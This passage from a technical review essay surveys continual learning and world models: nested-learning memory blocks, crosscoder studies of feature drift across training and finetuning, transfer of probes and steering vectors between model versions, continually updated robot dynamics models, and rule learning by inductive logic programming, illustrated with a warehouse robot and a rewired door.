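where the sum runs over those Cₗ tokens. Suppose three blocks update every 500, 2,000 and 8,000 tokens. Over a text of 8,000 tokens, the fastest block changes 16 times, the middle one four times and the slowest once. The fast block adapts quickly but soon overwrites what it has learned, while a slower block may still hold it. In some versions of the design, training also links the blocks' starting values, so that knowledge can return from a slow block to a fast one.

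The full model, Hope, adds a small memory module that generates its own training targets and learning rates, and so partly controls how it learns. This module builds on Titans, an earlier Google design. Transformer describes Titans as a frozen core model with a small memory beside it whose weights update whenever something surprising happens.

For one set of tests, Behrouz and colleagues converted Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters to Hope and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. They then tested the models on sorting customer queries and encyclopedia summaries into a growing number of classes. Hope was more accurate than both EWC and the same models learning from examples in their context.

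The clearest evidence that Hope retains some of what it learns comes from a test on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with few speakers. An ordinary model learned to translate each language from material in its context, but when it had to learn both in sequence, its translations were little better than with no material at all. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory learned both in sequence and almost matched the ordinary model's results on each language separately. The test covered only two languages, so it doesn't show whether Hope would retain what it learned over months of use.

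Hope is worse than a transformer at exact recall. It scored 14.8 at finding the right item among several similar ones in texts of 16,000 tokens, while a transformer scored 61.4. A version that kept ordinary attention and added only the new blocks scored 60.8. The blocks therefore look more useful as an addition to attention than as part of a replacement for it.

Behrouz and colleagues say they have not "solved" forgetting in general, because a network with limited capacity has to lose something to make room for new knowledge. In one version of the design, the faster blocks reset to their starting values when their context ends, so only the slower blocks learn anything lasting.

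Updating blocks at different speeds might help with readability, because an engineer would know how long each block's weights stay fixed. But a block's activations can change even while its weights are fixed. When fast blocks in earlier layers update, they change the inputs to slow blocks in later layers, so a probe on a slow block could go out of date before that block's weights change.

### The dispute over how near a solution is

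Researchers disagree about how soon continual learning will work well enough for general use. Transformer traces the dispute to June 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called its absence a "huge huge problem" that nobody would solve within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed some months later. In August 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited "some evidence" that the problem is "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

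Whether Douglas was right depends on what counts as satisfying. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects that simply scaling up current systems will produce something indistinguishable from human learning. If he is right, long contexts and good notes might be enough, without updating the weights during use. The note-keeping systems that Zhao and colleagues tested are not yet good enough.

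A stricter standard would require a general model to take new knowledge into its weights for months without losing what it already knew. Published results up to early October 2026 fall well short. Cursor updates a model many times a day, but only for programming, and it tests each version before release. Luo and colleagues found substantial forgetting after only five tasks, and Behrouz and colleagues don't claim a general solution. With less than three months of the year left, Douglas's forecast will probably fail by this standard, although a company may have better methods that it hasn't published. Patel's prediction covers several years, so it is too early to judge.

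The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks language models would transform the world even if they never learned continually. That may be true, but whether continual learning is close to being solved is a separate question.

### Following features through pre-training

People who want to understand an updating model need a way to compare its versions. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders, which learn one shared list of features for several versions of a network. The paper studied two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each model, it compared one middle layer across 32 of the 154 training snapshots that Pythia's developers had published.

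Most features followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the random starting weights, dropped sharply and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000, and more complex ones tended to peak later, though the correlation was moderate. Features that respond to the previous word appeared early, mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that help the model continue a repeated pattern appeared later, mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

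Around step 1,000, most features also turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. A probe from before this turn would have been almost useless afterwards. The features then rotated more slowly, and at step 143,000 they still pointed partly in the directions they had taken after the turn. Most features that emerged during training persisted through more than 60% of the snapshots.

*Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) also found that most of the change happens early in training. In two small Pythia models, the rate at which new features appeared fell about 40-fold over the first 1,000 steps and another tenfold over the rest of training. This suggests that later training mostly changes existing features, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to keep track of a mature model. But pre-training draws on the same broad mixture of text throughout, whereas a live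 update may pull a model towards one company's code or one user's habits. Features may not stay as stable during such updates.

Features can also change while test scores stay the same. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compared snapshots of a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters, taken during training. Even after accuracy had levelled off, features that detected particular word fragments gave way to more abstract ones, such as a detector for nouns formed from verbs. Some features faded and later returned. The paper compared how strongly each feature affected the model's answers at three snapshots. For a feature that detects the fragment "man", 52% of the total effect came at 1 billion training tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Anyone comparing only the first two snapshots would have concluded that the model had stopped using this feature.

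A shared dictionary of features makes it possible to compare snapshots of a model, but it loses some accuracy. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compared one shared dictionary with separate dictionaries for 32 snapshots of the part of Pythia-160M that turns activations into words. The shared dictionary explained up to 10 percentage points less of the variation at each snapshot, but it used only 1.9% to 3.5% of its features to describe each one, compared with 11% to 14% for the separate dictionaries. The lost accuracy is probably acceptable for tracking a model over time, because each numbered feature stays the same across snapshots.

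### Comparing a model before and after finetuning

After a live update, an engineer will mostly want to know which features are new. Crosscoders can get this wrong because they charge for the length of every feature's vector. Suppose a feature is active at strength 1 and its true vector has length c in one version of the model. If we ignore all other features, a crosscoder that minimises squared error plus a simple charge on length chooses the length d that minimises

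(c − d)² + λd

The best estimated length is d = c − λ/2, where c is the true length, or zero if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 0.5, a feature whose true length grows from 0.2 to 1 during finetuning gets estimated lengths of 0 and 0.75. Finetuning then appears to have created the feature, although it only strengthened one the model already had.

Ge and colleagues used linear probes to test whether vector length is a sound measure of a feature's strength. Their penalty is more elaborate than this one. They also found that a crosscoder occasionally splits one concept between two entries. In a comparison of two versions, such a split could look as if one feature had disappeared and another had appeared.

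The choice of text also affects which differences a comparison finds. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compares the base and chat versions of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. Chat models use special tokens to mark who is speaking, but the official format often breaks the base model, so the replication used a plain-text format for both versions. It notes that some features specific to the chat model may respond mainly to those special tokens. Using a format that works for both versions can therefore miss some of the features that finetuning added.

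*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) finetunes a small Gemma model separately on four tasks and finds the directions in which its activations drift. It then looks these directions up in sparse autoencoders that Google had trained on the original model, which avoids training new ones. Because the autoencoders stay fixed, any change in their output must come from the model. But a weaker signal may only mean that finetuning has rotated a feature, as with an old probe. The autoencoders also have no entry for a concept that the original model lacked.

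The drift can still reveal what a model has been trained on. Minder and colleagues reported in 2025 that narrow finetuning leaves readable traces in the difference between a model's activations before and after finetuning. These traces could help check a single update on one subject. An update that mixes the reactions of thousands of programmers is much less narrow, and its traces may be harder to read.

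### Moving probes and steering vectors to a new version

Engineers may not need to start again after each update if they can move their old tools to the new version. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested this on 110 pairs of models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Some pairs consisted of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. For each pair, they ran the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fitted a map from one set of activations to the other. They then used the map to carry over three tools:

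- a refusal direction, which makes a model refuse requests when an engineer adds it to the activations and comply when the engineer removes it
- a direction that separates correct from incorrect answers
- a probe for positive or negative sentiment

The choice of prompts used to fit the map made a large difference. With a map fitted on ordinary questions, the carried refusal direction had only 54% of the effect of one found in the new model itself. This rose to 102% when Armstrong and colleagues added unlabelled prompts of the kind the tool is meant for. For the direction that tracks correctness, the carried tool's share of the possible gain rose from 16–77% to 88–98%. Control directions achieved at most 1%, so the map did not produce these effects for arbitrary directions.

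Duan repaired old probes with a similar map, but the refusal test adds evidence that a carried direction can still control behaviour. For the warehouse robot, the result suggests that an engineer carrying over a probe for a door's state should fit the map on situations that involve doors, since random recordings from the building might not be enough. The engineer would also have to fit a new map after every update, which takes less work than labelling new data but must still be done within Cursor's five-hour cycle.

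Tools built for the original model often work on the changed one without any map between the two. Tsatsos found this for probes on distilled models, and cites work by Shrivastava and Holtzman in which probes trained on base models often transferred to the instruction-tuned versions. Sparse autoencoders often transfer too, but one trained on the base version of the first-generation Gemma model with 2 billion parameters reconstructed the chat version's activations poorly. Tsatsos also notes that finetuning preserves most of a representation but can change the parts that safety training targets, which may be the parts an overseer most wants to read.

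Even if a probe transfers perfectly to the updated model, it detects only what someone has already chosen to look for. A probe for the colour of the light won't show that the rule about the door has changed.

None of these studies follows one model's knowledge of its world through a long run of live updates. Ge and colleagues tracked pre-training, Armstrong and colleagues compared pairs of finished models, and most of Wang's simulated users needed fewer than 40 sessions. Extrapolating from such short comparisons is risky because small changes can add up or largely cancel out. Suppose each update rotates a feature by 2 degrees and Cursor releases 33 versions in a week. If every rotation goes the same way, the feature turns 66 degrees and an old probe picks up 41% of its signal. If the rotations go in unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, the feature turns only about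 11 degrees and the probe picks up 98%. To learn which is closer to the truth, researchers would need the saved weights from a real run of updates during which some fact about the model's world changed, as the door's rule did.

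## Robots and simulated agents that keep updating a dynamics model

A robot can use the outcome of an action to correct the action, as OpenClaw-RL does, and to improve its predictions of what such actions do. Many robots and game-playing agents make these predictions with a separate network, called a dynamics model, that learns the transition function from experience. Oh would call this an explicit world model, but further training can still overwrite what it has learned.

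### Practising inside the model

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes DreamerV3, an agent that outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with the same settings throughout. It has three networks. A world model predicts the results of actions, a critic estimates how much reward will follow from a state, and an actor chooses the actions.

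The world model compresses each camera image x into a short code z and keeps a running memory h of what has happened so far. At each step t it computes

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

ẑₜ ~ p(ẑₜ | hₜ)

x̂ₜ ~ p(x̂ₜ | hₜ, zₜ)

The first line updates the memory using the previous code and action a. The second guesses the current code from memory alone. The third, the decoder, turns the memory and the code back into an image. Training brings the guess ẑ closer to the code z that the real image produces, and the decoded image closer to the real one. Without the decoder, the network could make its codes perfectly predictable by giving every image the same code.

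The actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model generates, each starting from a recorded moment. The actor picks an action, the model predicts the next code and the reward, and this repeats for up to 16 steps. The critic estimates the rewards after that. The warehouse robot could practise thousands of approaches to the loading-bay door this way while it charges. But if its model still predicts that the door opens on green, this practice will teach it to go on green.

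When DreamerV3 acts in the real world, its actor chooses each action without simulating what comes next, and it does not use the part of the model that predicts the next code. Correcting only that part would not change the agent's behaviour until the actor had trained with the corrected model. Other agents plan at every step by simulating many action sequences in the model and carrying out the first action of the best one. In such an agent, a correction to the model can change the next action.

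### Why the model forgets

DreamerV3 trains on stored recordings of its own experience, which protects old knowledge as long as the recordings are kept. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned to collect diamonds in the game *Minecraft* from recorded data alone, as Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Forgetting becomes a problem when the data come from one task at a time and the old recordings are gone.

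*Knowledge Retention for Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports forgetting in the dynamics model of a simulated agent. The agent moved through a grid of 27 by 27 squares, divided into four rooms, and learned to reach a goal in each room in turn. The researchers then mapped how well the model predicted movement across the whole grid. With ordinary training, it was accurate only around the current task. The model had forgotten the earlier rooms rather than revised its predictions to fit a change, because their dynamics had stayed the same.

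Even a slightly inaccurate dynamics model can ruin a plan, because each predicted state is the input to the next prediction. *Tape* (2026), a benchmark that changes the rules of simple grid worlds, tested a model in the style of DreamerV3. Its single-step error was only slightly higher under unfamiliar rules (0.15) than under familiar ones (0.12), but the error grew about fourfold over 16 steps. Planning with the learned model met the strict standard of success in about 3.6% of cases, compared with 18.7% with the true rules.

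### Rehearsing generated experience

Sun and colleagues designed their method, DRAGO, for robots that cannot keep old recordings, for instance because of limited storage or privacy rules. It replaces the recordings with generated ones:

1. When a task ends, DRAGO freezes a copy of the dynamics model. A single copy covers all the tasks so far.
2. A generator network, trained on the states and actions of earlier tasks, produces plausible pairs of a state ŝ and an action â.
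3. The frozen copy predicts the next state for each pair.
4. The current model trains on these predictions together with real data from the new task.

The loss is the average of

‖s′ − T(s, a)‖² + λ‖T_old(ŝ, â) − T(ŝ, â)‖²

where T is the current model, T_old is the frozen copy and λ sets the weight of the rehearsal. The generator can forget too, so it trains on a mixture of new data and its own earlier samples.

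DRAGO also rewards the agent for returning to places that the old model predicted well but the current one does not. If e_old and e_new are the two models' errors on the step just taken, the reward simplifies to

1/(1 + e_old) − α/(1 + e_new)

where α balances the two terms. With α = 1, a doorway from an earlier task with errors of 0.1 and 1 earns 0.91 − 0.5 = 0.41. If both errors are 0.1, the doorway earns nothing. One policy pursues this reward while another pursues the task, and both supply data to the same dynamics model. This helps the agent find the connections between areas it learned separately.

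Sun and colleagues tested what the model had retained by giving the agent new tasks that combined old ones, such as walking from one room to another. They also tested two simulated bodies, Cheetah and Walker, on eight tasks that required switching between movements such as jumping and running. After only 20 episodes of practice, DRAGO scored highest on six of the eight, and EWC scored highest on the other two. On the switch from jumping to running backwards, DRAGO scored 332, a model that had simply kept training scored 74, and one trained from scratch scored 45.

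After 20 episodes, the model that had simply kept training beat the one trained from scratch on seven of the eight tasks. Sun and colleagues report that with longer training it did consistently worse than the one trained from scratch, which they attribute to loss of plasticity. DRAGO reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, and training from scratch remained best on one Cheetah task.

DRAGO has to be told when a task ends, and Sun and colleagues expect its generator to become "blurry" as tasks accumulate. DRAGO also assumes that the dynamics never change. Suppose the outcome at the loading-bay door is coded as +1 when it opens and −1 when it stays shut. After the rewiring, real attempts on green give −1, but the frozen copy still supplies +1. With λ = 1 and equal numbers of real and generated examples, the model minimizes its error by predicting 0, halfway between the old rule and the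 new one. The exploration reward makes this worse by discouraging the agent from visiting the door, where its model most needs correcting. The old model's error there is now 2 and the current model's is 1, so the reward is 0.33 − 0.5 = −0.17.

### Keeping all past data in two running sums

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, avoid forgetting by making the dynamics model much simpler. Their Online Agent first turns the state and action, x, into a long list of D features, φ(x), using fixed random numbers. Only K of these features are active at a time, with K much smaller than D. A single linear layer W then predicts how the state will change:

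y = φ(x)ᵀW

Only W learns. At each step, the ideal W is the one that best fits *all* the data so far, with a small penalty on large weights. This is regularised least squares, and the solution is

W = (A + I/λ)⁻¹B

where A is the sum of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ over all past steps, B is the sum of φ(x)yᵀ, I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To save time, the agent recalculates only the rows of W that belong to the K active features, so it follows the exact solution approximately.

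The sums explain why the agent doesn't forget. If a feature is active only when the robot drives at the loading-bay door on green, then for this feature alone, A is the number of attempts and B is the sum of their outcomes. After 100 successes, both are 100, and without the penalty the estimate is 100/100 = 1. If the robot then spends a year elsewhere in the building, both sums stay at 100 because other features handle that experience. The order of the data doesn't affect the sums, and they take up the same amount of memory however long the agent runs. The agent can also learn without identifying when one task ends and another begins.

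Liu and colleagues tested the agent on Continual Bench, where a simulated robot arm is surrounded by the objects for six tasks, including opening a door, pressing a button and closing a tap, and learns the tasks one after another. All the agents in the table received the reward for the current task and planned with a learned dynamics model. The last column shows how far an agent fell short of 100% success on the current task, averaged over the whole run.

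| Dynamics model | Final success on all six tasks | Average shortfall while learning |
|---|---|---|
| Deep network, current task only | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| Deep network, penalty on changing important weights | 40.0% | 33.6% |
| Deep network, limited store of old data | 61.8% | 30.8% |
| Deep network, all old data | 73.1% | 31.0% |
| Online Agent | 72.9% | 27.6% |

The Online Agent nearly matched the network that retrained on everything, used far less computation, and made fewer mistakes while learning. Agents that learned a policy directly, without a dynamics model, did much worse. One such agent, trained with EWC, finished at 31.5% and had an average shortfall of 77%.

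Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on the agent's regret, which is its total prediction loss minus that of the best fixed W chosen with hindsight. After T steps, the regret is at most proportional to

√(K² D log T)

Between a thousand steps and a million, log T doubles, so the limit on total regret rises by only about 40% and the average regret per step approaches zero. The paper calls its assumptions mild, but one requires the features of each new input to come ever closer to the average of past ones, which would fail if a robot entered an unfamiliar room. The benchmark is therefore better evidence for the agent than the proof is.

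### How perfect retention delays revision

Liu and colleagues designed Continual Bench so that the dynamics of its tasks never conflict, because they had found such conflicts in an earlier benchmark, Continual-World. Continual-World put a door's handle and a drawer's handle in the same position in the robot's input, although the door's handle moves in an arc and the drawer's in a straight line. A single model can't predict both motions unless it knows which object is present.

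The rewired door creates the same conflict, because the robot's input looks the same before and after. Suppose the robot succeeds 100 times on green before the rewiring and fails 10 times after it. The running sums become B = 100 − 10 = 90 and A = 110, so the estimate without the penalty is 90/110, or about 0.82. The model still predicts that the door will almost certainly open. The estimate reaches zero only after 100 failures, and −0.9 after 1,900.

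An agent can stay within the limit on regret even when its next prediction is off by 1.82. The limit compares the agent with the best *single* W for the whole history, and for these 110 attempts the best single estimate is also 0.82. The proof as stated does not cover this example, however, because it assumes that no target is negative.

Engineers often handle changing systems by giving old data less weight. In the simplest version, the agent multiplies both sums by a number such as 0.9 before adding the data from each new attempt. The table compares this with keeping all the data and with discarding the data from before the change.

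| Failures since the rewiring | Keep everything | Fade old data by 10% per attempt | Discard old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.80 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.82 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
| 100 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Discarding the old data lets the robot revise its model fastest, but after one failure it can't tell a rewired door from a jammed one. Fading the old data is a compromise, though it can reintroduce forgetting. If the sums fade at every step, wherever the robot is, the evidence about places it rarely visits disappears, and the penalty pulls those predictions towards zero. Fading only the entries for active features would avoid this in the example, but would work less neatly where features overlap. The Online Agent's update neither discards nor fades old data.

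Adding the door controller's version to x would also remove the conflict, but a person or some part of the system has to detect that the version matters.

### Using prediction errors as an alarm

In *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, Domberg and Schildbach (2026) prioritize updating the world model over preserving what it has learned. They train DreamerV3 until it performs well, then let it run while its world model keeps predicting the next 15 steps. They later compare these predictions with what happened and compute one average error for the robot's sensor readings and another for its reward. If either error moves more than three standard deviations from its recent average, DreamerV3 starts training again, using only data from after the change because older data may reflect dynamics that no longer hold.

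In one test, a simulated walking figure lost half the gear ratio in a random joint. Over ten runs, it was usually walking again in fewer than 10,000 steps, or two minutes of simulated time, though it still tripped occasionally. In another test, a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged industrial robot, had trained for 25 million steps before the motors in one hind leg lost two thirds of their speed. Its gait became stable after about 5,000 further steps on average. In one additional run, the gait never became stable and the training eventually stopped.

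Domberg and Schildbach also moved a one-tenth-scale model car from a simulator to a real track. The prediction errors jumped at once and the car started hitting the walls. Its driving became stable after about eight minutes of further training, and its reward returned to its simulator level after roughly 40,000 steps. The researchers then put socks on the rear wheels to reduce their grip. The reward fell by about 20%, and the car learned to drive a little slower. They argue that if the car had kept training on data from before the socks, it might have continued cornering too fast for longer.

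The alarm also has weaknesses. If the errors followed a bell curve, chance alone would put about one step in 370 outside the limits, or one every 18 seconds for a car that takes 20 steps a second. The alarm could miss gradual wear, because the recent average rises along with the errors. All the tests used sudden changes, so none covered this case. No test returned a robot to its original condition either, so we don't know how much it forgot. Domberg and Schildbach accept that the robot may lose old skills, since they want it to cope with changes that nobody anticipated.

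Further training also has less effect where the robot has had little success. In *Direct Experience World-Model Optimization*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two real robot hands pick up four objects from nine positions each. The model learned to predict what happens after both successful and failed attempts, since a failed grasp is still accurate evidence of how an object slips, but it imitated only the successful actions. After two rounds of training, success rose from 51.0% to 71.7% in the 29 combinations of hand, object and position that had at least one success in ten initial trials. In the other 43 combinations, the hands never succeeded before or after training.

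### When old experience still helps

Whether a robot should keep old experience depends on whether the past still predicts the future. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (Yuhang Sun, 2026) varies this in a simulation where a ball rolls through a circular maze of rings, and the gates between the rings open and close from one visit to the next. The state of a gate on one ring matches that of the next gate with probability 1 − ε. The agent counts how often they match, pooling the counts across the whole maze. If 9 of 10 pairs have matched, and the agent started with no preference, it expects the next pair to match with probability (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 83%.

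With ε = 0.1, no predictor can be right more than 90% of the time. The agent's accuracy rose from 56.4% without experience to 89.8% after 64 episodes, and its route corrections fell from 1.74 to 0.41 per episode. It was equally accurate at a place in the maze left out of training, where methods that stored whole episodes or separate counts for each place stayed at about 57%. With ε = 0.5, the gates were independent, and accuracy stayed at about 50% however many episodes the agent stored.

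The agent could also use the learned relation to change course before it saw a closed gate. In 15 trials where the original route had become impossible, it finished in 34.7 seconds on average, compared with 42.3 seconds for an agent that waited to see the gate. In another 15 trials where the gates changed but the route was still right, both agents took exactly the same time.

The lesson for the warehouse is to store how things change as well as how they are. If the electrician tends to rewire neighbouring doors together, one failure on green is a reason to check the next door. But the maze study doesn't show how quickly the agent would notice that the relation itself had reversed. Its counts are slow to shift, like the Online Agent's sums, so a long, consistent history would probably slow the revision.

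### Learning new rules during play

*How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano et al., 2026) measures how fast a dynamics model picks up individual rules in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The model, WARC, trains on recordings of other games and then watches someone play an unfamiliar one. It predicts each new frame, compares the prediction with the real frame and updates all 35 million of its weights before the next move. Each update also replays some earlier moves from the same game.

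Copying the previous frame already gets 98.8% of the cells right, so accuracy over the whole screen would be a poor measure of what a model has learned. Onoda and colleagues therefore identified 69 rules in the code of 20 games, such as "this tile rotates the piece that lands on it", and scored only the cells that a rule changed when it applied. WARC predicted 69.1% of these cells correctly, compared with 18.4% for the same model without updates. It learned about four in five of the rules reliably, half of them within about 80 occurrences. DreamerV3, with similar training and updates during play, reached 25.9%, but its training covered just 16 or 17 games, which may be too few for it.

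Some of this learning generalised. After 10 to 19 occurrences of a rule, WARC predicted about 80% of the changed cells correctly for key presses it had not seen in that place, and about 70% for new clicks. But it sometimes applied new rules too broadly. Once it had learned how an object moves, it often predicted that the object would pass through a wall. The first time something blocked a move, WARC correctly predicted no change for 58% of the cells that stayed the same, compared with 89% for the model without updates. Similarly, a robot that has just learned to wait for red at one door could wrongly apply that rule at every other door.

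Better predictions also helped an agent play. When WARC ranked the moves of a simple exploration program, the program's efficiency score rose from 0.15 to 0.46 on a scale that runs to 100. Even with perfect predictions the program scored only 1.39, so most of its weakness came from how it chose its goals and moves. Onoda and colleagues reset WARC to its original weights before each recording, so they measured how fast it learns but not how much it would retain from one game to the next.

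### What a person can read

The easiest way to inspect DreamerV3's world model is to watch what it predicts. Given five real images and a list of actions, it can predict the next 45 images of a maze or a walking robot. The warehouse manager could give it five images of the door with a green light, add the action "drive forward" and see whether the door opens in the predicted video. The manager could repeat this check after an update without training a new probe.

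The video shows a single prediction but not the rule behind it. If the door stays shut in the video, the model may be relying on the light, the time of day or a new scratch on the frame. To find out which, the manager would have to vary each of these and watch again. The video can also differ from the information that determines the robot's actions, because the actor uses the memory and code rather than the decoded images, and the decoder can leave out a detail that the code contains.

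Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, examined two other world models, IRIS and DIAMOND, which had learned the Atari games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions and the score from the models' activations, and nonlinear probes did only slightly better. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' predictions accordingly, so the models use this information. Like the probes for the Othello board, Zhang's probes read the current state, such as the ball's position, but not the rule for how the ball bounces. Both sets of probes could become inaccurate after a model is updated. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) cites a 2025 workshop paper that reverse-engineers the memory of DreamerV3.

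Onoda's test comes closer to reading the rules because it checks them one at a time, and it needs only the model's predictions. A warehouse manager could keep a similar list of rules, with a few test cases for each door, and run the tests after every update to reveal any correction that had spread to the wrong doors. But Onoda and colleagues could take their list from the games' code, while the manager would have to write one and might leave out an important rule.

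The Online Agent looks more transparent because its whole model is one formula. Its features never change, so a probe fitted to them stays valid after every update, unlike a probe fitted to a deep network that keeps training. An engineer can also see exactly which rows of W an update has changed. But the features are unnamed random combinations of sensor readings, so the engineer can't tell from a changed row that, for example, the door now opens on red.

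The estimate would be unusually easy to correct if someone had kept a log of the attempts. In the door example, subtracting the 100 old attempts from the sums leaves B = −10 and A = 10, and the estimate drops to −1 at once. But the engineer can't tell from the sums alone which attempts came before the rewiring, and so would need the stored data that the method was meant to make unnecessary.

Domberg and Schildbach's car shows why it helps for a model to predict named quantities. The socks barely changed the average prediction error, but they sharply raised the error for one sensor reading, how fast the car was turning. Someone who saw only the average might have missed the change, and the separate errors would have been a good clue that the car was skidding.

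The dynamics model for Yuhang Sun's maze also has named parameters: two for drag, two for contact with the walls and one for the delay in tilting the maze. After 2,000 observations, all five were within 4.7% of their true values. If the ball started to roll less freely, an engineer could watch the drag estimates rise and correct them by hand. The parameters have a clear meaning because Sun wrote the equations and left only the parameter values to be learned. If the floor became magnetic, the prediction errors would show that something was wrong, but none of the five parameters could represent the magnetism.

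## Logical rules repaired during interaction

Yuhang Sun's maze model learns only the values of its parameters. Inductive logic programming, a branch of machine learning that dates from 1991, learns whole rules. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive logic programming at 30*, describe the task as a search. The learner receives some background knowledge, along with examples of what is true and what is false, and looks for rules that imply the true examples and none of the false ones. A rule for the warehouse might be

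```
enters(R, D) ← drives(R, D), green(D)
```

In words, robot R enters through door D if R drives at D and D's light is green. Terms such as "enters" and "green" are called predicates, and R and D stand for any robot and any door. New rules are added alongside the old ones, so learning one doesn't overwrite another, whereas updating a network's weights can overwrite what it learned before.

### Inventing "unlocked"

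Suppose a warehouse door opens when its light is green, when a guard has released the latch, or when the fire alarm is ringing. A robot can then drive through, push a cart through or tow a trailer through. A learner with only these predicates needs nine rules, one for each combination. Predicate invention lets it introduce a new predicate that nobody supplied, here with the placeholder name inv1:

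```
inv1(D) ← green(D)
inv1(D) ← released(D)
inv1(D) ← alarm(D)
enters(R, D) ← drives(R, D), inv1(D)
```

With two similar rules for carts and trailers, six rules replace nine. A person would probably rename inv1 "unlocked". The reduction grows with the number of cases, so ten conditions and ten consequences would need 100 rules without the new predicate and 20 with it. If an electrician rewired every door to open on red, changing the first line would correct all three consequences.

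Meta-interpretive learning is one way to find such rules. A person supplies templates, called metarules, with blanks where the predicates go. One of the templates used by Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models Through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, is

```
P(X, Y) ← Q(X, Y), R(Y)
```

Filling the blanks with "enters", "drives" and "green" gives the first door rule. An ordinary logic program proves a statement by finding a rule whose left side matches it and proving each condition on the right. As *Logical reduction of metarules* (2019) explains, a meta-interpretive learner can also match the statement to a template. It records which predicates filled the blanks and puts them back into the templates to produce the learned program. If no known predicate fits a blank, the learner can create a new one and look for another template that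 defines it.

Templates keep the search manageable, but they exclude every rule that doesn't fit them. Cropper and Dumančić call the choice of templates a major challenge. Crespo-Fernández and colleagues reply that general templates can work in many domains, and that their system can make up for a missing template by combining others through invented predicates.

### Predict, compare, repair

Their system learns while it acts, without first collecting a set of examples. It describes each state of the world as a set of facts. To predict the next state, it removes some facts, adds others and assumes that everything else stays the same, so it needs no rules for the many things that a move leaves unchanged. Each cycle has five steps:

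1. The system predicts which facts the next action will add or remove.
2. It compares the prediction with what happens.
3. It locates the fault. If it missed a change, it lacks a rule. If it predicted a change that didn't happen, the rules behind that prediction are wrong.
4. It repairs the model. For a missed change, it fills in the templates in every way that would explain the change, inventing predicates where necessary, up to a fixed depth. For a false prediction, it deletes the rules responsible.
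5. A standard planner uses the repaired rules to choose the next actions.

Suppose the robot has no rules yet and drives through a door with a green light. The system predicted no change, so it might add two rules, "a robot enters if the light is green" and "a robot enters if the floor is dry". If the robot later drives at a door with a red light on a dry floor and stays outside, the system deletes the second rule. The model therefore contains every rule that the templates can express and experience has not yet refuted, and a reader can't tell by reading them which ones fit only by coincidence.

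The system also keeps a register of invented predicates, identified by their conditions, and reuses an entry when the same conditions come up again. This saves work, but it probably wouldn't merge the three ways of unlocking a door in the example above into one predicate.

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues prove that if the templates can express a correct set of rules, the system will find it. The system generates every candidate rule and deletes only those that an observation contradicts, so it always keeps the correct ones. But this assumes that a correct rule never becomes false. After the rewiring of the loading-bay door, a single failure would delete the rule "a robot enters if the light is green", whereas the Online Agent needed 100 failures to bring its estimate down to zero. But the deleted rule also covered all the other doors, where it is still true. The robot would relearn it the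 next time it drove through another door on green, then delete it again at the loading bay. To escape this cycle, the system would need to build a narrower rule from some visible fact that distinguishes the loading bay from the other doors.

### Why the number of doors doesn't matter

Rules that apply to any object of a kind are called lifted. Many other systems first write out a separate version of each rule for every combination of objects. A rule about moving from one square to another has 100 × 100 = 10,000 versions on a 10-by-10 grid and 100 million on a 100-by-100 grid, while a lifted learner needs only one. For a single round of rule building, Crespo-Fernández and colleagues give a worst-case cost proportional to

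M × Pᵏ × D

where M is the number of templates, P is the number of predicates that may go in a blank, k is typically 2 and D is the maximum depth of invention. With 5 templates, 20 predicates and a depth of 3, this comes to 5 × 400 × 3 = 6,000, whether the building has four doors or 400.

The amount of computation does grow with the vocabulary. Doubling the number of predicates to 40 raises the formula's result to 24,000, and the system adds predicates as it learns. To limit this growth, a person assigns each original predicate a type, such as "door" or "robot", and the system considers only combinations with matching types. The formula also leaves out planning, which usually takes longer in a larger building.

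### The lava test

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues tested the system on Lava Crossing, a level from the game collection MiniHack in which an agent must cross a 10-by-10 grid without stepping into lava. After 23 steps the model had settled at 43 rules, 28 of which defined invented predicates. The agent failed in its first episode and reached the goal in its second. PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that Dohare and colleagues also used, first succeeded in episode 129 and began to converge only around episode 300. The learned rules also worked on a larger grid without further training.

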